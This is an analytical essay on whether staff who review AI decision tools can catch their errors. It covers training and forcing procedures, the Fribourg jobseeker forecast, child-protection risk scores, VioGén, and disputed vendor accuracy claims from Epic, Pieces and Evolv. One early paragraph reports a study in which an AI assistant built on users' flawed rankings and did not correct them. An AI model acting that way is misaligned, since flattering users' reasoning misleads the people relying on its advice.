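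Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer can also push them towards under-reliance. The dermatologists all worked this way, and they kept 90% of the wrong answers that correct advice could have fixed. There was no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the procedure contributed. This procedure seems best suited to tools that staff follow too readily, and to decisions where following a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

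Users often tell chatbots what they already think, which may make the advice they get worse. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The worse a person's first ranking, the worse the advice they got, apparently because the model built on their reasoning instead of correcting it. The participants received training in prompting, which for some focused on this problem, but preliminary results suggest such training may not be enough. A worker who decides first should therefore keep that decision out of the prompt.

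The wording of a forcing procedure matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several procedures on people who reviewed an AI's writing plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. People who had to consider the plan's assumptions judged most accurately whether it contained errors. Those who had to consider "what if" questions did worse than people with no forcing procedure. The advantage of the assumptions procedure was not consistent once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, so it needs further testing before it can be recommended.

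### How long the lessons last

In the experiments on practice, researchers tested people soon after the training, with the same tool, so the results don't show whether a nurse who practises on faulty alerts in January is still checking in June. If experiencing failures makes people more careful, the long runs of correct outputs that a good tool produces should make them less careful again. Employers could counter this with short practice sessions every few months, or by adding closed cases with known errors to the ordinary workload and telling staff afterwards which errors they missed. They would need to let staff know about this practice and make sure that no planted error affected a real decision.

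Updates are a more serious threat to training that teaches where a tool fails. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make its users' decisions worse, because the AI no longer behaves as they have learned to expect. Suppose staff have learned that a tool summarizes scanned files poorly, so they check those summaries carefully and accept the ones made from typed files. An update then makes the tool much better at summarizing scanned files but introduces a fault in how it handles typed ones.

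| Faulty summaries | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Among 100 scanned files | 40 | 10 |
| Among 100 typed files | 5 | 15 |
| All 200 files | 45 | 25 |
| Missed by staff who check only scanned files | 5 | 15 |

The update removes almost half of the faulty summaries, but staff miss three times as many as before. If the vendor announced only the improvement in accuracy, staff would have no reason to change their habits. Before relying on old training, a deployer should rerun the practice cases on the new version and tell staff which kinds of error are new and which no longer occur. Vendors can update a language model several times a year, so lessons about its weaknesses may need replacing more often than most agencies hold training days.

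### What this means for rules on AI literacy

Training with no proven effect on decisions can satisfy a rule that requires only "AI literacy", such as the one in the EU's AI Act. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI literacy training, probably more than most caseworkers or police officers will get, and planted errors still considerably reduced their accuracy. Attendance records and questionnaires are poor evidence that training works, because people can report higher literacy without getting better at rejecting wrong outputs.

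A more useful rule would require employers to test how well staff review outputs from the tool they use. Each person could review 40 past outputs, half of them faulty, while the employer records how many faulty ones they catch and how many sound ones they reject. Twenty faulty outputs are too few to judge one person fairly, but 30 staff would provide 600 decisions on faulty outputs, enough to show which kinds of error they miss. Staff would probably catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the test, because people become more alert when they expect errors and half the test outputs are faulty. If trained staff still missed half of the faulty outputs in the test, the employer could not reasonably count their review as a safeguard.

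## Whether staff can act on what they know

Staff who can recognise a faulty output in a test may still follow one at work, where they have a queue of cases, a supervisor and targets to meet. An experiment by a Swiss employment service suggests how much these pressures matter, even when caseworkers are free to ignore a tool.

### A forecast for jobseekers in Fribourg

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in the canton of Fribourg. The employment service wanted to identify early which people were at risk of long-term unemployment and give them more support. After meeting a new jobseeker, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation, confidence and job applications, and estimated how long the jobseeker would be unemployed. A statistical model combined these answers with administrative records to make its own prediction.

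The caseworker saw that prediction in a randomly chosen half of cases. The analysis covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers, who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. Every caseworker had jobseekers in both halves, so differences between caseworkers cannot explain the results.

The screen displayed the prediction as a "barometer". It showed the predicted duration, the person's risk group compared with other jobseekers, and a reminder of the caseworker's own estimate, according to the final report on the pilot, *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* (Arni and Schiprowski, 2015). Caseworkers were then asked how realistic the prediction seemed. The report's description of the screen mentions no margin of error, and Arni and Körtner write that caseworkers did not know how precise the algorithm was.

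The model was very imprecise. When the developers tested it before the launch, its average error was between 58 and 93 days, depending on the group of jobseekers. Across all 5,806 people in the pilot, the average error was 137 days, compared with 127 for the caseworkers' estimates. In the cases that Arni and Körtner analysed, the model's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. When its predictions for two jobseekers differed by 100 days, their actual periods of unemployment differed by only about four days on average, compared with 33 days for the caseworkers' estimates.

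The early figures were too optimistic because the developers had to finish the model before they knew how long most people in their data would be unemployed. They had followed these people for at most 141 days, and about 90% were still unemployed. They filled in the missing durations using similar jobseekers from earlier years, then measured the model's accuracy against data that included those substitutes. A manager who passed on in good faith the accuracy figures available at launch would therefore have misled the caseworkers.

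The caseworkers could not easily have discovered the problem themselves. They rated 66% of the predictions as realistic, probably because a forecast of five months seems plausible for most jobseekers, even if it reflects nothing about the person. The prediction also corrected the caseworker's estimate in the right direction about 60% of the time, but a tool that predicted the median duration for everybody would also be expected to do so more than half the time.

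### More help for people who needed it least

Caseworkers gave a second estimate about three months later, though only 37% of cases have both estimates. When the model predicted 90 days or less, caseworkers who saw the prediction lowered their estimates by about 24 days more than those who did not. The 24-day figure is imprecise, and the difference was small for longer predictions.

The predictions had a clearer effect on whom caseworkers met. If a jobseeker had a predicted duration of 90 days or less, showing caseworkers the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about six percentage points, even though official guidelines recommended less frequent meetings for people who could easily find work. Jobseekers with long predictions, whom the service had wanted to help, did not get extra meetings. Caseworkers' use of training programmes, sanctions and application requirements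 changed little.

The extra meetings may have helped the people who got them. Jobseekers with short predicted unemployment were about seven percentage points more likely to find work within three months if their caseworker had seen the prediction. After a year the difference was smaller and statistically uncertain. Arni and Körtner found no sign that these people ended up in worse-paid jobs. But the tool failed to direct support towards people with poor prospects, which was why the service had introduced it.

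### Blame as an explanation

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Swiss employment offices are judged on an index that gives half its weight to getting people back to work quickly. About a quarter of caseworkers have written targets linked to this index, and supervisors discuss results informally with most of the others. Without a prediction, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether someone stayed unemployed because the case was hard or because the caseworker did too little. But if the tool predicted 60 days of unemployment and the person is still unemployed after 150, the caseworker looks responsible.

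In their model, supervisors expect a case to end within κ × p days, where p is the predicted duration and κ sets how strict they are. The caseworker expects the person to be unemployed for b days without extra help, and effort e, between 0 and 1, reduces this to b × (1 − e). To avoid blame, the caseworker therefore needs an effort of at least 1 − κp/b. If κ is 1 and b is 100, a prediction of 80 days requires an effort of 0.2, 60 days requires 0.4, and 200 days requires none.

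If the caseworker expects 300 days and the tool predicts 60, the required effort is 0.8, and the caseworker may decide that the case is lost anyway. Under the model, effort should therefore rise most when the tool predicts a short period of unemployment and the caseworker expects one too. The table below, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows how seeing the prediction changed the chance of a second meeting within 30 days, in percentage points.

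| | Caseworker expected up to 90 days | Caseworker expected 91–180 days | Caseworker expected over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicted up to 90 days | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| Tool predicted 91–180 days | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
| Tool predicted over 180 days | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The largest increase is where the model implies it should be, but the rest of the table matches the model less closely. When the tool predicted a short period, the increase was larger if the caseworker expected more than 180 days than if they expected 91–180 days, even though the longer expectation should have made the target seem further out of reach. This is not strong evidence against the model, because the estimates for single cells are imprecise.

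Caseworkers in the control group, who saw no predictions, did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. This counts against the alternative explanation that caseworkers always favour easy cases because these produce good results. But caseworkers who saw a prediction that someone would find work soon might have taken it as a sign that a little extra help would be effective, and the control group cannot rule that out. Arni and Körtner acknowledge that they did not observe whom caseworkers thought they could help most.

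Blame avoidance is therefore a plausible explanation for the result, but the experiment did not test it. The model assumes that supervisors look at the predictions when they judge performance, but the paper does not report how often they did so or whether caseworkers feared it. A direct test would be to hide the predictions from supervisors in some offices and check whether the extra meetings for easy cases disappeared.

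If the interpretation is right, telling only the caseworkers about the tool's error would not have removed the pressure. A caseworker might know that a 60-day prediction was nearly worthless and still worry about a supervisor who took it seriously. The supervisor would also need to know this and stop using the prediction as a standard.

### Screeners who doubted the wrong scores

Staff can sometimes spot bad outputs without being told anything about a tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examined a glitch in Allegheny County's child-protection tool that had caused some screeners to see different scores from those the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

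The screeners did not know about the glitch, but they had heard the allegation and searched the family's records before they saw the score. A score that did not fit that evidence could make them suspicious, although the glitch often changed scores only slightly. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the same glitch, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. This suggests that access to other evidence mattered more than experience, though the study did not compare the two directly.

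The result shows that staff with their own evidence about a case can recognise when a particular output is wrong, which the Fribourg caseworkers apparently could not do. The screeners may still have missed some errors, and the county still had reason to tell them which inputs the system was miscalculating, because they could then have checked those facts first.

### Teams that explained the score away

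In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county let randomly chosen teams see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of being removed from home within two years. These teams were supposed to form an initial view before taking the score into account.

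The caseworkers had received three hours of training, which covered some of the tool's limits, including that the score did not account for the current allegation. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Caseworkers could learn much more about what a score meant from this rate than from the score alone, although the rate was a forecast and not a tested error rate.

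The caseworkers talked only about the score, and scores near the middle frustrated them. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Even children with the highest possible score had only about a one in three chance of removal, so a 12 did not mean even odds. A caseworker who had looked at the removal rates would have seen this, but would still have had to decide what level of risk justified an investigation, because the county had set no threshold.

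Nobody questioned the score when it agreed with the team's decision, but when it disagreed, caseworkers usually explained why the tool must be wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context they had. Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool left out the new allegation. Others were mistaken, as when caseworkers attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which the model did not use.

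Knowing a tool's limits can therefore give people reasons to keep a decision they have already made. The objection that the tool "doesn't know about the new allegation" applies to every score, including those that agreed with the team, but caseworkers raised it only against scores they disliked. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and no statistically significant link between scores and decisions overall.

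The study did not follow the children, so the teams may have been right to overrule the tool. It took place soon after the launch, in one county, with caseworkers who knew that researchers were recording them. The teams also decided before they saw the score, and the experiments on training showed that people who have already decided may be reluctant to accept even good advice.

Other agencies have had different results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals, in which supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and little changed for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial did not test the effect of information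 about the score's errors, but it shows that child-protection staff do not always explain scores away.

Staff may also defer too much. *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that child-protection workers under time pressure follow the algorithm's recommendation by default. Using data from 2010 to 2023, it compares US agencies before and after they adopted such tools and finds that investigations confirmed maltreatment substantially less often after adoption. Deference could explain this decline, but the agencies may have changed which families they investigated for other reasons, and the data do not record how workers reached their decisions.

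### When departing from the tool is costly

The Colorado teams could overrule a score just by saying they disagreed with it. Other workers have far less freedom. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer can raise that level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

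Like any agreement rate, that figure does not show how often officers were wrong to agree. But the design gives them little reason to disagree. Raising the level requires a justification and commits the police to more work, such as more frequent contact or patrols, while leaving it unchanged requires nothing more that day.

The rule also limits which information officers can use. Because they may not lower a score, they could not act on learning that many high scores were false alarms. They could use information about women whom the software wrongly rated as low-risk, and doing so could save lives. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined 98 killings of women, and that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. That figure is not an error rate, since most women assessed receive one of those ratings and many deaths would occur among them even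 if the tool were fairly accurate. To recognize similar cases, an officer would need to know what those 55 had in common.

The reported pressure at UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, was more explicit. One of its subsidiaries used an algorithm to predict how many days older patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a single patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide, not to make coverage decisions.

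A lawsuit against the company alleges that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals against refusals of coverage. Very few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably the most likely to do so, so the real error rate could be much lower. If STAT's account is correct, even an employee who knew the exact error rate and saw that a patient needed another week would have had to choose between the patient and the target.

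A calculation shows how such penalties can cancel the effect of disclosure. Suppose a worker wants only to avoid blame, and expects k times as much blame for rejecting a correct output as for following a wrong one. If the worker estimates that an output has probability q of being wrong, they will reject it only if q is greater than k × (1 − q), which means q must be above k/(1 + k). If both mistakes bring equal blame, k is 1 and the worker rejects outputs they think are more likely wrong than right. If k is 4, the worker rejects only outputs they think are more than 80% likely to be wrong.

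Suppose a good disclosure raises the worker's estimate for one kind of case from 30% to 60%. A worker who faces equal blame will change the decision, but a worker whose k is 4 will not. A researcher who measured only decisions would conclude that the second worker had ignored the information. Real workers also care about clients and about being right, so few would follow this rule strictly, but they would still need to be more certain before acting when the penalty is heavier.

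The endocrinologist in the earlier example, who risked a legal claim by rejecting an AI tool's flag, faced this kind of imbalance. If staff expect blame whatever they do, as the critics of human oversight fear, a written warning may only make them more anxious.

### The effort and time a correction takes

Even without a penalty, rejecting an output usually takes more work than accepting it. In the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when flagging it meant they also had to supply the right answer.

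Many workplaces have the same imbalance. If a form requires a reason only when workers depart from the tool, agreeing is the quickest way to finish. An employer could require a short reason either way, or let workers mark an output as doubtful and pass it to a colleague. Staff would learn nothing new about the tool from either change, but they could more easily act on what they already know. The experiment's participants were not professionals with clients to protect, who might try harder to correct a mistake. They also did not have a day's worth of other cases waiting.

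In the tumour-cell experiment described at the start, Rosbach and colleagues gave the 28 pathology experts only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common genetic test. By that measure, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it.

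With the countdown, the experts' final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. There were only 19 cases in each group, so this difference could be partly due to chance. Across all images, the experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had less time, and this effect was statistically significant.

The ten-second countdown clearly reduced experts' accuracy only when they worked alone, so it doesn't follow that experts in a hurry should work without the tool. Someone with ten seconds may sensibly rely on it more than someone with ten minutes. But this also means that a warning to check the AI's estimate carefully will help least when the AI's errors are most harmful. The countdown also differs from normal laboratory work, where the pressure comes from the number of cases and people can choose which ones to spend more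 time on.

### What has to be in place first

Telling workers about a tool's limitations can improve their decisions only if they have other evidence about the case, time to examine it, and permission to depart from the tool's output in whichever direction that evidence points. Supervisors must also judge workers by the quality of their decisions, not by how closely they follow the tool. If any of these conditions is missing, even an accurate and well-designed disclosure may have no effect.

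Time and information are worth much more together than separately. Suppose a caseworker receives 30 AI summaries a day, six of which contain a serious error. Twelve of the summaries come from scanned files, including five of the six with errors. Checking a summary against its file takes ten minutes and always reveals any serious error.

| Time for checking each day | Errors found by checking at random | Errors found by checking scanned files first |
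|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One hour | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Two hours | 2.4 | 5 |

Telling the caseworker about scanned files doubles the number of errors found, but only if the caseworker has time to check. If an agency shortens the time for each case because it has bought an AI tool, it may cancel the benefit of warning staff to check the output.

An employer can find out whether staff miss errors mainly because they lack information or because of their working conditions by planting the same kinds of error in two similar sets of closed cases. Staff review the first set in a quiet room, with enough time and no targets. They later review the second set mixed into their ordinary workload, with the same precautions as for planted training cases. If they catch 30% of the errors in both settings, they probably don't know what to look for, and better disclosure or training may help. If they catch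 70% in the quiet room but 30% at work, they already know enough to do much better, and the employer should look first at the workload, forms and targets.

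## What buyers learn from vendors and pass on to staff

An employer can tell staff how often a tool is wrong only if someone has properly measured its error rate. The Fribourg employment service had accuracy figures at launch, but they were far too optimistic. In three well-documented American cases, buyers relied on a vendor's accuracy claims that researchers or regulators later challenged.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

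Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easier to treat if doctors catch it early. In 2018 Epic, the health records company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 76–83%, where 50% is no better than chance.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 63%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught, and it identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one in every 38 stays with an alert.

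The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. An alert that arrives after the doctor has acted can look accurate in this test without helping anybody. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

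The study measured the alerts but did not examine what Michigan's nurses knew about them. Epic's figure was too high for Michigan, so a hospital that gave it to its nurses in good faith would have misled them.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients' records, and reported an AUC of 83–86% at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 82% to 92%, so Epic's figure held up much better this time. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

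By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally, though some organisations that kept the original may have tested it on their own patients and found it adequate.

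### Why a vendor's figure may not hold locally

The revised model's results show that a lot can differ between hospitals even when the vendor's figure is sound. For each health system, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
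|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The model separated septic from non-septic patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its flags were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A nurse could not have worked out that share for either site from Epic's AUC.

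Thresholds do not transfer well either. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases at MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and MetroHealth would have caught more cases at Michigan's threshold of 14, but with many more false alarms.

How well the sepsis model works depends on the kind of patient as well as how common sepsis is. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original model that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals with the most to gain from a good alert.

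A model's performance also depends on when a hospital records its data. Epic advises against using the revised model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers excluded these patients from the 60% in the table. If these patients are counted as missed, the model would have identified about 42% of sepsis cases in advance at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. Emergency doctors should know that the lack of an alert in the first hour may mean only that the blood count is not ready.

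Hospitals may also run different versions under the same name. All four health systems had adjusted the revised model to their own past patients before using it, so their results do not show how well it works without that adjustment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the unadjusted version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

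Their study also shows that one version in one hospital group can have two very different accuracy figures.

| How the researchers counted | AUC | Correct flags | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per patient | 86% | 14.5% | 6 |
| Repeated predictions during the stay | 62% | 4% | 24 |

Counting one result per patient measures whether the model produced any alert before a patient's sepsis began. This method makes the model look better, partly because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Counting repeated predictions is closer to what a nurse experiences when judging each alert as it arrives, although the result depends on how far ahead the researchers look. A nurse could therefore be right that nearly all the alerts are false even if an information sheet correctly gives the 86%.

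Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 53%, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can mute the alert that would have come just before the patient became septic. A vendor's test of the model alone would not reveal this problem, because each hospital chooses its own muting rule.

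### Pieces and its "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Hallucinations are false or misleading statements by the AI. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), such claims led four major Texas hospitals to give Pieces their patients' data in exchange for summaries. The attorney general found the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that advertising it may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces settled in 2024 and denied wrongdoing. Texas did not publish its own error rate, so the case does not establish how often the summaries were wrong.

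No hospital could realistically have checked the claim. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than one summary in 100,000, a hospital would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find none. At ten minutes each, that would take one physician about 25 years. A hospital that reviewed 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could rule out only rates above about 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

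Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews only those. The measured rate of severe hallucinations therefore depends on how many the second AI catches. If it missed nine in ten, the true rate would be ten times the measured one, and the physicians would not see the missed errors.

The advertised rate also counted only errors that Pieces rated "severe" on a scale it had developed itself. A busy doctor could easily take "less than 0.001%" to mean that the summaries had almost no mistakes. The company's marketing encouraged that reading by promising that the product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

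Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly explain what its accuracy measures mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them, as Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024) report in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. For five years it must also give its hospital customers documents on the data behind its products and the products' intended use, known limits, risks and likely misuses, according to Alder in the *HIPAA Journal*. The attorney general urged hospitals to consider whether AI products are appropriate and to train their employees accordingly, but the settlement binds only Pieces.

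In its reply, which Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reproduces, Pieces pointed out that it paid no penalty, that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products, and that the industry has no common scale for classifying such errors. Without a common scale, vendors cannot easily compare their products fairly, but this is also a good reason not to advertise an error rate without explaining the scale behind it. Hospitals can make their own comparison by choosing an error they care about, such as a wrong drug or a missing allergy, and counting it in a few hundred summaries from each product.

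### Evolv's weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said more than 800 schools in 40 states had them. In November 2024 it accused the company of misleading its customers. According to the complaint, Evolv had led schools to expect that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

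In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner, and another student was stabbed with it. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and its false alarm rate rose to 50%. This almost certainly means that half the people who walked through set it off wrongly, not that half the alarms were false, because then the other half would have been real weapons and the school would have been finding them constantly. In a school with 1,000 students, that rate would mean about 500 needless bag searches every morning. If somebody brought in a weapon once a year, guards would face about 90,000 false alarms for each real one, which would teach them to wave people through.

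In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives. This time it told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. Schools had needed this information before they signed their contracts, which generally ran for several years.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms, which a court approved that December. Evolv may make claims about its products' performance only if it has sound evidence for them, and it had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The notice to these schools, in wording set by the court, said that the FTC considered some marketing claims misleading, but it did not list the claims or give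 any detection or false alarm rate. The order does not require anyone to inform the guards and teachers who operate the scanners.

Schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying could not cancel under the order, presumably because they had had a chance to see how well the scanners worked. A month's trial would reveal false alarms but very little about missed weapons, because few if any students would carry a weapon during the trial, and nobody would notice a knife that got through. To measure misses, a school would have to send staff through with test weapons, with the scanners set to the sensitivity it planned to use.

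Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that many schools kept the scanners. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a scanner can be a deterrent even if it misses knives. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* found that some Utah schools had problems with the machines, while others valued them as a deterrent. But guards who believe a scanner detects every weapon may stop looking for other signs that someone is armed.

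### Who must tell whom

The Texas and FTC settlements each bind one company. The more general rules come from the EU's AI Act, three 2025 memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to US federal agencies, and Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The table shows whether each duty ends with the organisation that buys the tool or reaches the person who uses it.

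| Rule | Who must do what | How far the duty reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The vendor gives the buyer instructions that include accuracy and known limits | The buyer |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The vendor designs the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits | The worker, through the design |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The buyer follows the instructions and assigns oversight to competent, trained people | The worker, but with no duty to pass on figures |
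| AI Act, Article 4 | Vendors and buyers support their staff's AI literacy | The worker, in general terms |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency tests high-impact AI and trains the people who operate it | The worker |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | The agency secures the information and monitoring rights it needs in its contracts | The buyer |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | The vendor of a language model supplies a card describing it, guides for users and a way for them to report problems | The buyer for the card, the worker for the guides and reports |
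| UK transparency standard | The public body publishes a record of the tool | The public |

Most of these duties have not yet taken effect in Europe. In July 2026 the EU postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 until December 2027 at the earliest, because the technical standards vendors need to comply were not ready. Even then, vendors will have to give the accuracy figures only to the buyer, because the Act defines "instructions for use" as information the provider supplies "to inform the deployer" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

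Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, describes the article's relaxation as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An employer can provide that with a general course that never mentions the error rate of the tool its staff use. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses to keep records of the measures they take.

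The American memorandum M-25-21 goes furthest in requiring agencies to prepare the workers who use AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, and ensure that operators have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output and manage the risks. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum sets no standard for how many errors an operator should be able to catch, and it does not cover state child-protection agencies, city police or private hospitals.

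M-25-22 gives agencies a way to find out what they are expected to know under M-25-21. It directs them to write contracts that let them monitor a product's performance and require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, concerns language models and has the narrower purpose of carrying out President Trump's order that the models agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. The documents it requires from vendors could be useful for other purposes too. AI developers already publish model cards like these with their new models, but a card for a model that can do thousands of tasks will rarely cover the task a particular caseworker uses it for.

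Under the British standard, public bodies should publish what a tool does, how it performs, what it shows the decision-maker and what training its users need. Government policy, not statute, makes this compulsory for central departments and for public bodies that deliver services, but not for councils or police forces. The requirement therefore doesn't cover most of the tools that English social workers use. A published record can also be vague, as the Disclosure and Barring Service's record is about training. Still, a caseworker or union representative can read the record and ask why the performance field contains no figure.

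### What a purchasing team can do with the figures

The case for giving information to institutions is strong here. The hospitals in the Boston study ran Epic's revised model without showing its patient scores to clinicians. From eleven weeks of data, they learned that a threshold of 25 would catch about 650 sepsis patients, miss about 400 and wrongly flag about 3,800. In total, it would flag roughly 58 patients a day across three hospitals. Unlike a nurse given the same figures, a purchasing team can compare the daily flags with the number of nurses on duty, try a different threshold, ask the vendor to adjust the model, or decide not to switch it on.

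A buyer also has the most influence before it signs a contract, and that influence will matter more to American hospitals once HTI-5 abolishes the model cards. The buyer can make payment depend on a local test, require notice of every update, and reserve the right to cancel if the tool falls short. Many of the schools that bought Evolv's scanners could cancel early only because the FTC intervened.

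All this depends on buyers testing the tools, and many do not. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. When a hospital skips these checks, its staff may be worse off than if nobody had claimed responsibility for them, because they can reasonably assume that the hospital would not have installed an untested alarm. City governments face a harder task, since more than half of the vendor fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined contained no performance results.

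*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 groups representing health providers urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. They are right that a vendor knows its model better than a hospital does, and a small clinic cannot employ statisticians. But Epic could not have learned from its own three test sites that Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37, because finding those thresholds required each hospital's own records.

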